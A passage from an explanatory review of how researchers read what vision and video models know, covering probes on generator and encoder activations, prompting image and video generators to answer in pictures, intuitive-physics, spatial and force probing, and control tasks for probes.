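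In these generators, a linear probe trained on clean features also works during generation. At each noise level, an ideal denoiser predicts the average of all the clean features $Z$ that could lie behind the noisy ones, $z_t$. For a linear probe $r$, the score of an average is the average of the scores:

$$r\left(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid z_t]\right) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(Z) \mid z_t\right].$$

Suppose the noisy features could equally well become a cat, which a linear "cat" probe scores at 4, or a dog, which it scores at −2. The probe then scores an ideal denoiser's prediction at 1, the average of the two. A nonlinear probe wouldn't generally give the average, and real denoisers only approximate the ideal one. The readable meaning also comes from the pretrained encoder, so this method provides little evidence about whether generating pictures teaches a model what they show.

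Wang and colleagues used such probes to steer the generator towards a chosen class or layout. Pushing the features only along the probe's direction could raise the probe's score without changing the picture to match, a failure they call "probe hacking". Their best method also adjusted the features that the probe doesn't read, using the denoiser's response to the push.

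## Prompting image and video generators to answer in pictures

Researchers can also study a generator by giving it a picture and asking it to draw the answer. A drawn depth map can have a separate brightness for every pixel, so it carries far more information than a VLM's single-letter answer. A generator can also outline shapes that a VLM would have no word for. Prompting should therefore work best when the answer is a picture.

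### Turning a drawing into a score

Di, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, split the procedure into two steps. A generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and an instruction $p$ and draws a new picture. A fixed program $E$, the same for every generator, then converts the drawing into an answer:

$$\hat z = E(G(x, p)).$$

Their benchmark, ProbeGen, uses this for three tasks. One is segmentation, which means marking exactly the pixels that belong to an object. The prompt asks for the object in white and everything else in black, and the program picks the brightness threshold that best separates light pixels from dark ones. It then compares the white region $P$ with the correct region $T$ by their overlap, $|P \cap T| / |P \cup T|$. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, they cover 120 in total, so the overlap is 80/120, or 67%.

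For depth, the prompt asks for a grey picture in which closer points are brighter. The brightness $\hat d$ isn't a distance in metres, so the program finds the scale $s$ and shift $t$ that bring $s\hat d + t$ as close as possible to the true distances, which means the score tests only relative depth. For example, brightnesses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would fit distances of 1, 2 and 3 metres perfectly, with $s = -10/3$ and $t = 11/3$.

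For counting, the generator puts a small red dot on each object of a given kind, and the program counts the round red spots that weren't in the original picture.

A video generator can also show the steps towards an answer. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a picture of a maze as the first frame and told it to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one. A program tracked the red circle from frame to frame and rejected any video in which the red circle crossed a wall or the green one moved.

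### Veo 3 without training for the task

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3 on 62 tasks, with twelve videos for each, and judged the results themselves. The model sharpened a blurred picture in all twelve videos and drew the edges of objects in eleven, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once. They take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, but one success in twelve is weak evidence, especially when a lucky guess can succeed.

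They measured seven more tasks on larger sets of pictures, usually with ten attempts per picture. Reporting the best of ten can make a result look much stronger than it is. In one task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a photograph against a white background. For up to 93% of photographs, at least one of the ten videos showed the right number. But the photographs contained one to nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number

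$$1 - \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10} \approx 69\%$$

of the time. The maze result is more convincing, because a random path rarely reaches the goal without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

In segmentation, Veo 3's overlap with the correct answer was 0.74, about the same as the 0.73 of Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Veo's score uses the best frame of its best video, chosen by comparison with the correct answer. Veo often keeps changing a scene after completing the task, so a user wouldn't know which frame to take.

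More attempts don't always help. In one test, Veo 3 had to complete visual analogies, each with three possible answers. It did well when the change was in colour or size, but did worse than guessing when an object had to be reflected or rotated. Taking the majority vote of ten attempts made the reflection and rotation results even worse, because Veo 3 tended to use the wrong axis each time.

Some of Veo's successes may come from the language model that rewrites users' prompts before Veo receives them. Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a VLM, couldn't reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the picture, so Veo's successes on those are better evidence of its own abilities.

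Veo 3's failures included pushing a golf ball through a vase neck too narrow for it. It also couldn't draw a proper depth map, and at most separated the foreground from the background. But King and colleagues' trained decoder could read depth from Veo 3's activations, so the failed drawing doesn't show that Veo 3 lacks information about depth. It may have failed partly because it had to follow an unfamiliar colour scale.

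### Teaching a generator the format

If generators mainly lack practice with the format, a little training should help a lot. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* tests this with Vision Banana, a version of Google's Nano Banana Pro trained further on its usual data mixed with a small share of vision-task examples.

The answers use colour codes that a program can reverse. For segmentation, a prompt might ask for skateboards in pure yellow, and the program collects the pixels closest to that colour. For depth, a distance of $d$ metres first becomes a number between 0 and 1. With the researchers' settings, their formula simplifies to

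$$f(d) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2}.$$

This gives 0.17 for 1 metre, 0.75 for 10 metres and 0.99 for 100 metres, so nearby distances take up most of the range. Each number corresponds to a colour on a fixed path from black to white. Reversing both steps converts a colour back to a distance in metres, without the fit to the true distances that ProbeGen needs.

The researchers compared Vision Banana with specialist models such as SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model. Of the models in the table, only Lotus-2 had trained on any of the test datasets, which was one of the four used to test how well models estimate the direction surfaces face.

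| Task | Vision Banana | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling street scenes (overlap, %) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) |
| Finding an object from a description (overlap, %) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Finding an object by reasoning (overlap, %) | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Depth (% of pixels within a factor of 1.25) | 92.9 | 91.8 (Depth Anything 3) |
| Direction of surfaces (mean error in degrees) | 18.9 | 19.6 (Lotus-2) |

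Vision Banana is thus about as good as the specialists, but its lead in depth estimation depends on the dataset. Depth Anything 3 was better on two of the four datasets in the average. On a fifth dataset, of street scenes, Vision Banana got 64.3% of pixels right, compared with 84.0% for another specialist.

Vision Banana's results also depended partly on language models. In the reasoning task, Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each question into a plain description before Vision Banana drew anything. In another test, most questions asked for objects that weren't in the picture, and a smaller Gemini model decided which requested objects were present. Vision Banana scored 47.5 overall, and the best rival that hadn't trained on the data scored 24.6. On only the objects that were present, Vision Banana scored 56.0 and the best such rival 55.2, so the smaller Gemini model accounted for much of the overall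 lead.

The researchers conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the necessary representations and that the training only made them accessible. But as with LoRA, the training may also have taught the model some of the task. Testing generators without this training helps separate existing knowledge from what the training added.

### Untuned generators and specialists

Di and colleagues ran such a test on 500 pictures from each of 11 datasets. The table compares Nano Banana 2 with the best specialist on each dataset. Higher overlap and lower error are better.

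| Test | Nano Banana 2 | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an object by reasoning (overlap, %) | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| Objects in paintings (overlap, %) | 82.5 | 75.5 |
| Objects in manga (overlap, %) | 55.4 | 18.0 |
| Described objects in photographs, RefCOCO (overlap, %) | 70.4 | 79.4 |
| Indoor depth (error, %) | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Depth in driving scenes (error, %) | 18.3 | 10.2 |

The generator did better than the specialists on unusual pictures and on questions that need reasoning, but worse on familiar kinds of data. The RefCOCO specialist had trained on that dataset.

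For reasoning, the main comparison is with SAM 3 guided by Qwen3-VL, which scored 60.7 with the 8-billion-parameter version and 62.5 with the 32-billion-parameter version. In the Vision Banana comparison, SAM 3 scored 77.0 when guided by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different procedures, but the specialists' deficit probably came largely from the weaker language models. Nano Banana 2 can also answer in text, so its reasoning may not be purely visual either.

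A weak language model is less likely to explain the manga result, because the larger Qwen3-VL raised the specialist's score only from 13.7 to 18.0. Di and colleagues argue that generators were probably trained on many manga drawings but hardly any with objects marked out. If so, their success on manga is good evidence that learning to generate pictures also teaches a model to recognise what the pictures show.

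These results partly support the claim that tuning only brought out abilities the model already had. Without tuning, Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 on the reasoning task, with no separate model to interpret the questions. But none of the untuned generators could reliably draw which way surfaces face, and some produced maps that looked plausible but were entirely wrong. The tuned Vision Banana matched specialist models on this task, so tuning may have taught it more than an output format.

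A generator can also seem to have learned a task by itself when its earlier training included that task. Qwen-Edit-2511 had a depth error of 8.9% in driving scenes, lower than any specialist's, but its developers had included depth maps in its training. The developers of the other leading generators don't disclose their training data, so the same could be true of theirs.

Drawing didn't make counting more accurate on average. Nano Banana 2, which drew dots, was off by an average of 7.3 objects, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which wrote a number, was off by 4.4. Dots can also merge when objects are close together. But drawing did lead to fewer very large errors. The root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, was 15.5 for Nano Banana 2 and 23.7 for Gemini.

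Many other generators failed to produce a usable answer, so their perception could not be tested. GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 used the right format but redrew the scene, so the answer no longer lined up with the original image. In one case they gave bottle caps new designs. Seedream 4.5 often returned a nearly unchanged copy of the input. A model that fails in these ways may still have identified the object.

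Specialists are also far cheaper to run. On the same hardware, Depth Anything V2 processed 828 pictures a minute and Qwen-Edit-2511 only 1.5.

### Rewording the instruction

The effect of wording varies widely between models. Di and colleagues compared a prompt that only told the model to segment an object with one that also specified white on black. Specifying the colours barely changed Nano Banana 2's overlap, from 77.0% to 76.7%, but raised GPT-Image-2's from 24.6% to 52.5%. Some of that gain may come from the scoring, since a correct outline in other colours could fail the brightness threshold.

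Veo 3 was very sensitive to wording in Wiedemer and colleagues' symmetry test, where it had to mirror a pattern of coloured squares. With letters and other familiar shapes, the best of ten prompts succeeded 48% of the time and the worst 8%. With random patterns, the best succeeded 68% of the time and the worst 4%. The best prompt told Veo to reflect the pattern instantly and leave the existing squares alone. Asking for a realistic animation that filled in the grid worked badly.

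### Redrawing a sketch as a photograph

*Visual prompt engineering for video models* (Geirhos, Li and colleagues, 2026) also changed the input image. The researchers used 100 simple sketches in which a ball rolls down several ramps towards one of three buckets, and Veo 3.1 had to generate the ball's path. An image editor turned each sketch into a photorealistic image of a billiard ball and wooden shelves, and the researchers checked that this hadn't made the puzzle easier.

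| Picture | One video (% correct) | Majority vote of 20 videos (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Photograph | 59.3 | 68.0 |

Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy. A single video generated from the photograph was more accurate than a vote among 20 videos generated from the sketch. Redrawing and voting together added 26.7 points, although Geirhos and colleagues report 27.7.

The two conditions differed in more than the pictures. The photographs came with a more detailed text prompt, with instructions for Veo to keep the boards still and never let the ball move up. The researchers also removed the buckets, so that the prompt rewriter couldn't name the right one, and used a different program to detect where the ball landed. They also tested the new prompt with pictures that had depth but unnatural textures. Most of the video models did no better on these than on the sketches,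 so the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

Finding a better picture automatically was harder. Geirhos and colleagues had a VLM propose 20 new versions of the first ten puzzles. One raised Veo 3.1's accuracy from 57% to 73%, but the others helped little. The researchers picked the best version by its score on the same ten puzzles, so some of that gain may be luck.

Rewording the instructions can help as much as changing the picture. In a task where three numbers must disappear in order, Veo 3.1 succeeded 4% of the time with the original prompt and picture. The best of 20 new instructions raised this to 86%, and the best of 20 new pictures raised it to 76%, though on average new pictures helped more than new instructions. The test had only five original pictures, and the model that proposed each version also wrote the rules for scoring it. The prompt rewriter may also have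 worked out the order of the numbers. Still, the whole system could do much better than the original 4% suggested.

Realism seems to help by keeping the scene stable. Geirhos and colleagues made a simple animation of moving circles more realistic in steps, until it showed rail wagons on tracks. People judged whether objects in each video kept their shape and didn't randomly appear or vanish. None of the videos passed in the plainest version, while 59% passed in the most realistic one. If a ramp changes shape halfway through a video, the answer can be wrong even if the model represented the original scene correctly.

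The advantage of realism didn't carry over to image generators. When Nano Banana 2 had to draw where the ball landed, it was right for 37% of the sketches and 21% of the photographs. It did better when it answered in words, getting 58% of the sketches and 50% of the photographs right.

### The case for prompting as a scientific method

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan defend prompting as a way to study language models. They compare a model to an unfamiliar organism, whose behaviour scientists can study without opening it up. They call language the model's "native interface", the one it was trained to use. Researchers can change a prompt and observe the effect, just as they can with an activation.

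They mainly argue that prompting finds abilities nobody knew to look for, such as solving harder problems by writing out the reasoning, while work on activations has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. They consider the two methods complementary, since prompting is better for finding out what a model can do and studying its internals is better for finding out exactly how it does it.

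The experiments on generators support the argument about discovery. Wiedemer and colleagues could explore 62 tasks quickly because they didn't need labelled data and a new probe for each. Holtzman and Tan also argue that sensitivity to prompts is useful evidence about what influences a model. The experiment with circles and rail wagons is a good example, because an unexplained difference in scores led to a specific finding about unstable scenes.

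Well-designed prompts can also show that a high score is misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro, answering in text, predicted the right bucket for 96% of the original sketches. Geirhos and colleagues then turned the buckets upside down, so that no ball could fall in, and offered "no bucket" as an answer. Accuracy fell to 4%, and in 87% of cases Gemini named the bucket that would have been right before the change. When asked directly, it always correctly said that the buckets were upside down. Prompting alone therefore showed that the model could report the relevant fact but didn't use it in its prediction.

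The idea of a native interface is harder to apply to generators. Veo seems to work best with realistic scenes, but Nano Banana 2 did better with sketches and written answers. Researchers have to find out by experiment which format suits a model, and calling the most successful one "native" doesn't explain why it works.

Critics of prompting object that researchers can keep trying prompts until the score looks good. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model can't answer without a prompt, so researchers should evaluate the two together. That is reasonable if the goal is the best result. But in the ball puzzle, the combined system also included an image editor and a VLM that chose the best edit. Its 59.3% score measures what that whole system can do and is only indirect evidence of what Veo represents.

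Wiedemer and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on Veo's abilities because a better prompt might always raise them, so a failed prompt can't show that an ability is missing. A higher score after redrawing also doesn't show which part of the process improved. Veo may predict the ball's path better from a photograph, or it may predict the path equally well from a sketch and then draw it badly. Researchers could test this by training a probe to predict the right bucket from the activations for each kind of picture. If the probe did equally well on both, the problem with sketches would mainly be in how Veo draws the path.

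## Decoding physics and space from video models

Veo accepts instructions, but many video models, including the V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders, take only a video as input and return only activations. Researchers can't prompt these models with a question such as whether a ball should fall, so they have to read what the models have learned about physics from their activations.

### Prediction error as surprise

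Developmental psychologists test infants' understanding of physics by showing them two matched scenes, one of them physically impossible, and checking which one they look at longer. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted this test to V-JEPA. The model has an encoder, which turns frames into features, and a predictor, which estimates the features of parts of the video the encoder hasn't received. Because the predictor comes with the model, the readout needs no training.

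At each starting frame $t$, the encoder reads a few frames and the predictor estimates the features $\hat z_t$ of the frames that follow. The encoder then computes the features $z_t$ of what really follows, and the surprise is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1.$$

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, the screen drops, and the predicted features are (2, 1). If the ball is there and the real features are (2, 1.5), the surprise is 0.5. If the ball has vanished and the real features are (0.5, 0), the surprise is 2.5. Garrido and colleagues averaged $S_t$ over each video of a pair and classified the one with the higher average as impossible.

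V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes in which objects vanish, jump or change shape. It scored 66% on GRASP, which simulates a wider range of events, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers ran the same test on VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of features. They also prompted two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with both videos and asked which one broke the laws of physics. All three models did only slightly better than untrained networks. More detailed prompts and step-by-step reasoning didn't help the VLMs. Qwen's probabilities for the two answers were often close to 50%, so they didn't show a clear preference that was missing from its text answers.

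The comparison wasn't entirely even, because on InfLevel the VLMs received 1 or 1.5 frames per second and V-JEPA received 6. Both VLMs are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. For every model, the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best test score for each physical property. With one fixed number, the scores were lower, but V-JEPA still scored above chance.

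V-JEPA's 98% score depends more on comparing matched pairs of possible and impossible videos. On a larger IntPhys test set, choosing the video with the higher average surprise gave the wrong answer for only 0.3% of the pairs about vanishing objects, compared with 12.5% for people. When V-JEPA judged each video separately, its error was 38%, where 50% is chance. Surprise depends on everything that is hard to predict in a scene, and the violation adds little to the average. In the smaller IntPhys set, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. Using the highest surprise in each video instead of the average reduced the single-video error from 38% to 19%, compared with 24% for people. But a smaller V-JEPA, which was wrong on only 1.4% of the pairs, still had an error of 40% on single videos. The 98% score therefore shows that violations usually raise the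 prediction error, but not that V-JEPA could reliably pick out an impossible event in an ordinary video.

Realistic scenes make the signal harder to find. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced photorealistic settings and moving cameras because models like V-JEPA had nearly saturated the first version. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that, in example pairs from IntPhys 2, V-JEPA's surprise rose and fell similarly for the possible and the impossible video. This was true even of a pair the models classified correctly, so a little noise can change the answer.

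V-JEPA also did better on some properties than others. On GRASP, a mid-sized version scored 98% on tests of whether unsupported objects fall, compared with 58% for untrained networks. It did not clearly beat the untrained networks on collisions, solidity or constancy of colour. Garrido and colleagues suspect the frame rate was too low or collisions were rare in the training videos. But surprise depends on both the encoder and the predictor, so a low score could come from a failure in either.

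### Physics probes across training methods

A trained probe tests the encoder without the predictor. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three versions of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and LTX-Video, a 13-billion-parameter video generator. The probes read each model at four depths, and LTX-Video also at ten noise levels.

They used two tests, IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). Each IntPhys 2 scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and counts as correct only if the probe rates both possible clips above both impossible ones. A random ranking would be correct one time in six. MVP pairs similar videos, only one of which is plausible, and the probe has to classify both correctly. Guessing independently on each video would get both right a quarter of the time.

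The linear probe and a small neural network read the average of all the activations, while the attention probe read them separately. The scores at the best layer were, in per cent:

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, network | IntPhys 2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, network | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
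| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

On MVP, the choice of probe mattered far more than the choice of model. With a linear probe alone, V-JEPA would have seemed to contain only moderate information about plausibility, but the network probe nearly doubled its score on the same averaged activations. On IntPhys 2, the network probe helped only some models, while the attention probe helped all except LTX-Video.

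The information was usually weakest in the early layers. With the small network, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys 2, about chance level, a quarter of the way through the model and 54% three quarters of the way through. The best layer for the attention probe varied. On IntPhys 2, it was layer 16 of 32 in V-JEPA, 24 of 32 in VideoMAE and the last of 40 in V-JEPA 2. In LTX-Video, it was the middle layer on both tests.

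VideoMAE had the highest score on IntPhys 2, which complicates the conclusion from the surprise tests that predicting features works and predicting pixels doesn't. VideoMAEv2's pixel predictions did poorly at identifying the impossible video, yet probes on both versions of VideoMAE recovered a good deal of information about plausibility. The IntPhys 2 ranking is uncertain because the test had only 51 scenes, which gives each score a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE models of equal size weren't statistically significant. LTX-Video's low MVP score with the attention probe is a clearer result, and it came despite a search over more settings. With the linear probe, however, LTX-Video had the highest MVP score of the six models.

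The MVP results also show how much a readout can gain from training. Nearly all of the selected pairs came from InfLevel and GRASP, where using V-JEPA's surprise to pick the right video had worked less than 70% of the time. The attention probe classified both videos correctly in 95% of pairs. It may have used information that prediction error does not capture, but it was also trained on nearly 3,000 labelled pairs, so it could learn what violations look like in these particular scenes.

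Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames to check whether the probes relied on the order of events. V-JEPA's MVP score fell from 95% to 72%, but V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 stayed at 61%, so that probe didn't rely on the correct order. Repeating a single frame throughout each video reduced V-JEPA's MVP score to 11%. Some of this drop is due to the test's design, because two matched videos can look identical in a single frame, and the probe then gives both the same answer.

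### Four levels of spatial ability

A plausible video can still leave out most of the room. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested whether activations also describe surroundings that the camera no longer shows. They used clips from a camera moving through furnished rooms, and trained probes on ten frozen models for tasks at four levels:

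1. **Spatial structure:** estimate depth and the camera's position, tell objects apart, and match points between views.
2. **Object persistence:** give the direction of an object that has left the view.
3. **Predictive update:** given a camera movement, predict the features of the view that will follow.
4. **Actionability:** given a picture of a goal, choose a movement that brings the camera closer to it.

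The table shows six of the models. The camera score runs from 0 to 1. For future views, the probe's prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the features of the right view than to those of any of 827 other views.

| Model | Depth (loss) | Matching views (% correct) | Camera position and angle | Object out of view (error in degrees) | Finding the future view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
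| Fast3R | 0.139 | 98.1 | 0.387 | 32.8 | 1.3 |
| VideoMAE | 0.297 | 91.2 | 0.203 | 36.5 | 5.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.271 | 92.6 | 0.185 | 45.3 | 6.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 0.361 | 82.2 | 0.065 | 62.4 | 2.6 |
| DINOv2 | 0.142 | 95.6 | 0.041 | 65.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.224 | 93.9 | 0.027 | 68.6 | 17.1 |

DINOv2 was almost as good at depth and matching views as Fast3R, a model built to reconstruct 3D scenes, but its error for objects out of view was twice as large. VideoMAE did worse than DINOv2 on everything visible except the camera's position, but located out-of-view objects much better. Across all ten models, the ranking for out-of-view objects agreed fairly well with the ranking for the camera's position (a correlation of 0.76) and less well with the other rankings. This makes sense, because finding a chair that is now behind the camera requires knowing how far the camera has turned. DINOv2 processes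 each frame separately, so its probe had to infer the camera's movement from the separate frames' features.

Fast3R may lead partly because its training data included some of the rooms in the test. The ranking of the other models depends on which layer the probe reads. At the layers chosen for the table, VideoMAE's error was about 9 degrees lower than V-JEPA 2's. With the best layer for each model and clips of eight frames, V-JEPA 2 was slightly ahead, with an error of 28.8 degrees against VideoMAE's 29.4.

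A small error doesn't prove that a model remembers the object either, because the probe also received a vector describing the object, taken from the frames that had shown it. When Yin and colleagues gave the probe only the current frame and this vector, the error rose by about 10 degrees for V-JEPA 2 and Wan, and by 2 degrees for VideoMAE, which was within the margin of error. Even with no activations from the clip, V-JEPA 2's error rose by only 9.7 degrees. Much of the probe's accuracy on V-JEPA 2 must therefore come from the object's vector or from regularities in the clips, such as where things usually are once the camera has moved past them.

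Scores for predicting future views are hard to compare between models, because each model has to find the right view among its own features. The scores should also be compared with a simple baseline. In a separate test of one-step prediction, V-JEPA 2's probe found the right view 13.0% of the time, while copying the last frame's features found it 19.9% of the time. The probe did use the camera movement, since its accuracy at choosing among eight similar views fell by 18.8 points when it was given the wrong movement.

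A probe can miss information that is present in a model's features, as happened with V-JEPA 2's predictor. A depth probe trained on features of real frames had an error of 0.182 on real frames and 0.246 on predicted ones, slightly worse than the 0.241 from always guessing the average layout. A new probe trained on the predicted features reduced the error to 0.223, so the predictions had preserved some depth information, but in a form that the first probe couldn't read.

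At the fourth level, the researchers first had a probe choose between two camera movements. For four of the models, the probe picked the movement that led closer to the goal 76% to 80% of the time. A probe given only the two movements, without any picture, scored 68%. Giving the probes the wrong goal reduced their accuracy to between 56% and 64%, so they were using the goal.

When the probe had to produce a movement itself, the goal no longer helped. Replacing the goal with one from another room turned the predicted movement by 30 to 46 degrees. But compared with the wrong goal, the right one changed the share of movements that made progress by only −2.3 to +1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. A probe this simple, trained on about 1,000 examples, may be unable to turn a goal into a movement, so the result doesn't rule out that a larger controller could do so from the same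 activations.

### Force and the meaning of a low score

Contact forces are harder to see than positions because two doors can swing open along the same path while one needs a much stronger pull. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (Tristram, Killeen and Navab, 2026) tested 13 kinds of models, including image and video encoders, video generators and models that control robots. It used two sets of videos with measured forces. In Hoi!, a person opens doors and drawers with a gripper that contains a force sensor, while one camera films from the person's viewpoint and another from the gripper. RH20T shows robots doing more than 140 tasks.

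Their probe applies the same linear readout to each patch and takes the highest value as the force at time $t$:

$$\hat y_t = \max_k \left(w^\top z_{t,k} + b\right).$$

They measured whether the predicted force rose and fell with the real one during each contact (the correlation $r$) and how close its values were to the real ones ($R^2$). The two can differ widely. If the real forces are 2, 6 and 10 newtons and the predictions are 1, 2 and 3, $r$ is 1, while $R^2$ is about −1, which is worse than always predicting the average.

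Nearly all the probes detected when the gripper was touching something, including those on encoders that process one image at a time. They were much worse at predicting how strong the contact was. The highest average correlation was 0.53, for V-JEPA 2.1 with the gripper camera on Hoi!, and no model explained more than 17% of the variation in force. On RH20T, the highest correlation was 0.20. Nearly half of the contacts there stayed below 5 newtons, and no model's correlation on those exceeded 0.04. On contacts above 20 newtons, V-JEPA reached 0.48. Training on robot data made no measurable difference in three of four comparisons and gave mixed results in the fourth.

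Prompting didn't do reliably better. The researchers gave four VLMs 16 frames from each of 131 contacts and asked for the peak force. GPT-6 Astra ranked the contacts by force moderately well (correlation 0.46), but it overestimated almost every peak and was off by 11.2 newtons on average. Claude Fable 5.1 was off by 5.7 newtons, about the same as the V-JEPA probe, but its correlation was 0.09. Guessing the typical peak from the training data every time would have given an average error of 6.7 newtons. As with the finger angles, a VLM can capture some of the variation but get the scale wrong, or the reverse.

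It is tempting to conclude that the models don't represent force. But a probe's score only sets a lower limit on what the activations contain. Apart from sampling error, for activations $h$ and a force $y$,

$$R^2_{\text{probe}} \le 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid h)]}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},$$

where the right-hand side is the score of the best possible readout. A high score on new videos shows that the information is there. A low one could mean that it is missing, that the probe can't read it, or that the probe had too little data to learn how.

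Tristram and colleagues tested several of these explanations:

- **The wrong scale:** They rescaled each probe's output to fit the test data as well as possible. V-JEPA's $R^2$ with the gripper camera rose only from 0.17 to 0.19.
- **The wrong training objective:** They retrained probes with three other loss functions, including two that ignored moments without contact. None improved $R^2$.
- **Too simple a probe:** On the last layer of V-JEPA 2.1, with the camera at the person's viewpoint, a linear probe had a correlation of 0.37 and an attention probe 0.44. $R^2$ rose from −0.14 to 0.07. For VideoMAEv2, the attention probe did worse than the linear one, at 0.26 against 0.31.

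The linear probe therefore missed some of what V-JEPA encodes, though the attention probe still recovered little. The attention probe's design may also have favoured V-JEPA, since the researchers chose it from 36 versions using that model. The probe had 4.3 million parameters and less than an hour of training video, which may have been too little data to show how much a stronger readout can recover.

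These checks support the limited conclusion that none of the tested readouts recovers force accurately from these frozen activations. A robot controller that relied on a similarly simple readout would probably miss most of the force too. The activations may still contain the information, and even if they don't, the model isn't necessarily at fault, since friction and weight may leave no visible trace.

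Training the model on force gives some evidence about that last possibility. Fine-tuning V-JEPA with LoRA on RH20T's force labels raised the correlation on new RH20T videos from 0.19 to 0.33 and $R^2$ from 0.10 to 0.23, with the same kind of linear probe. Without any training on Hoi!, the fine-tuned model and its probe reached a correlation of 0.21 on that dataset's gripper-camera videos, up from 0.03. So the videos contain more information about force than a linear probe could read from the original activations. LoRA may have taught V-JEPA to extract this information, or may have made information already in the activations easier to read. The researchers tried the attention probe only on Hoi!, so training it on the original V-JEPA's activations from RH20T, which has about 13 hours of training video, would help distinguish these two explanations.

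## When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

In the force experiments, a low probe score did not show whether the information was missing. A high score can also mislead, because a probe has its own weights, trained on labelled examples, and will use anything in the activations that predicts the labels. A probe for boats, for example, may respond to water. Even when a probe reads the right property, the model may never use that property.

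### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "river" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

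$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

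Chandhok and colleagues and Shkolnikov used a weaker control, shuffling the labels of individual pictures. These random labels have no pattern that carries over to new pictures, so even a very powerful probe will fail on the test set. For pictures, a closer equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's control would give each truck model a random label and test the probe on new pictures of the same truck models.

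Low selectivity can come from the activations or the control task as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe was the least selective in the comparison, reaching 74.5% on random tags, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. Activations can make memorising easy if they clearly identify each word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorising is the best strategy.

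Researchers can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat them by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers could apply the same approach to Khoshnoodi and Bargal's exercise videos by shuffling the counts among clips of equal length.

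### Usable information and conditional probing

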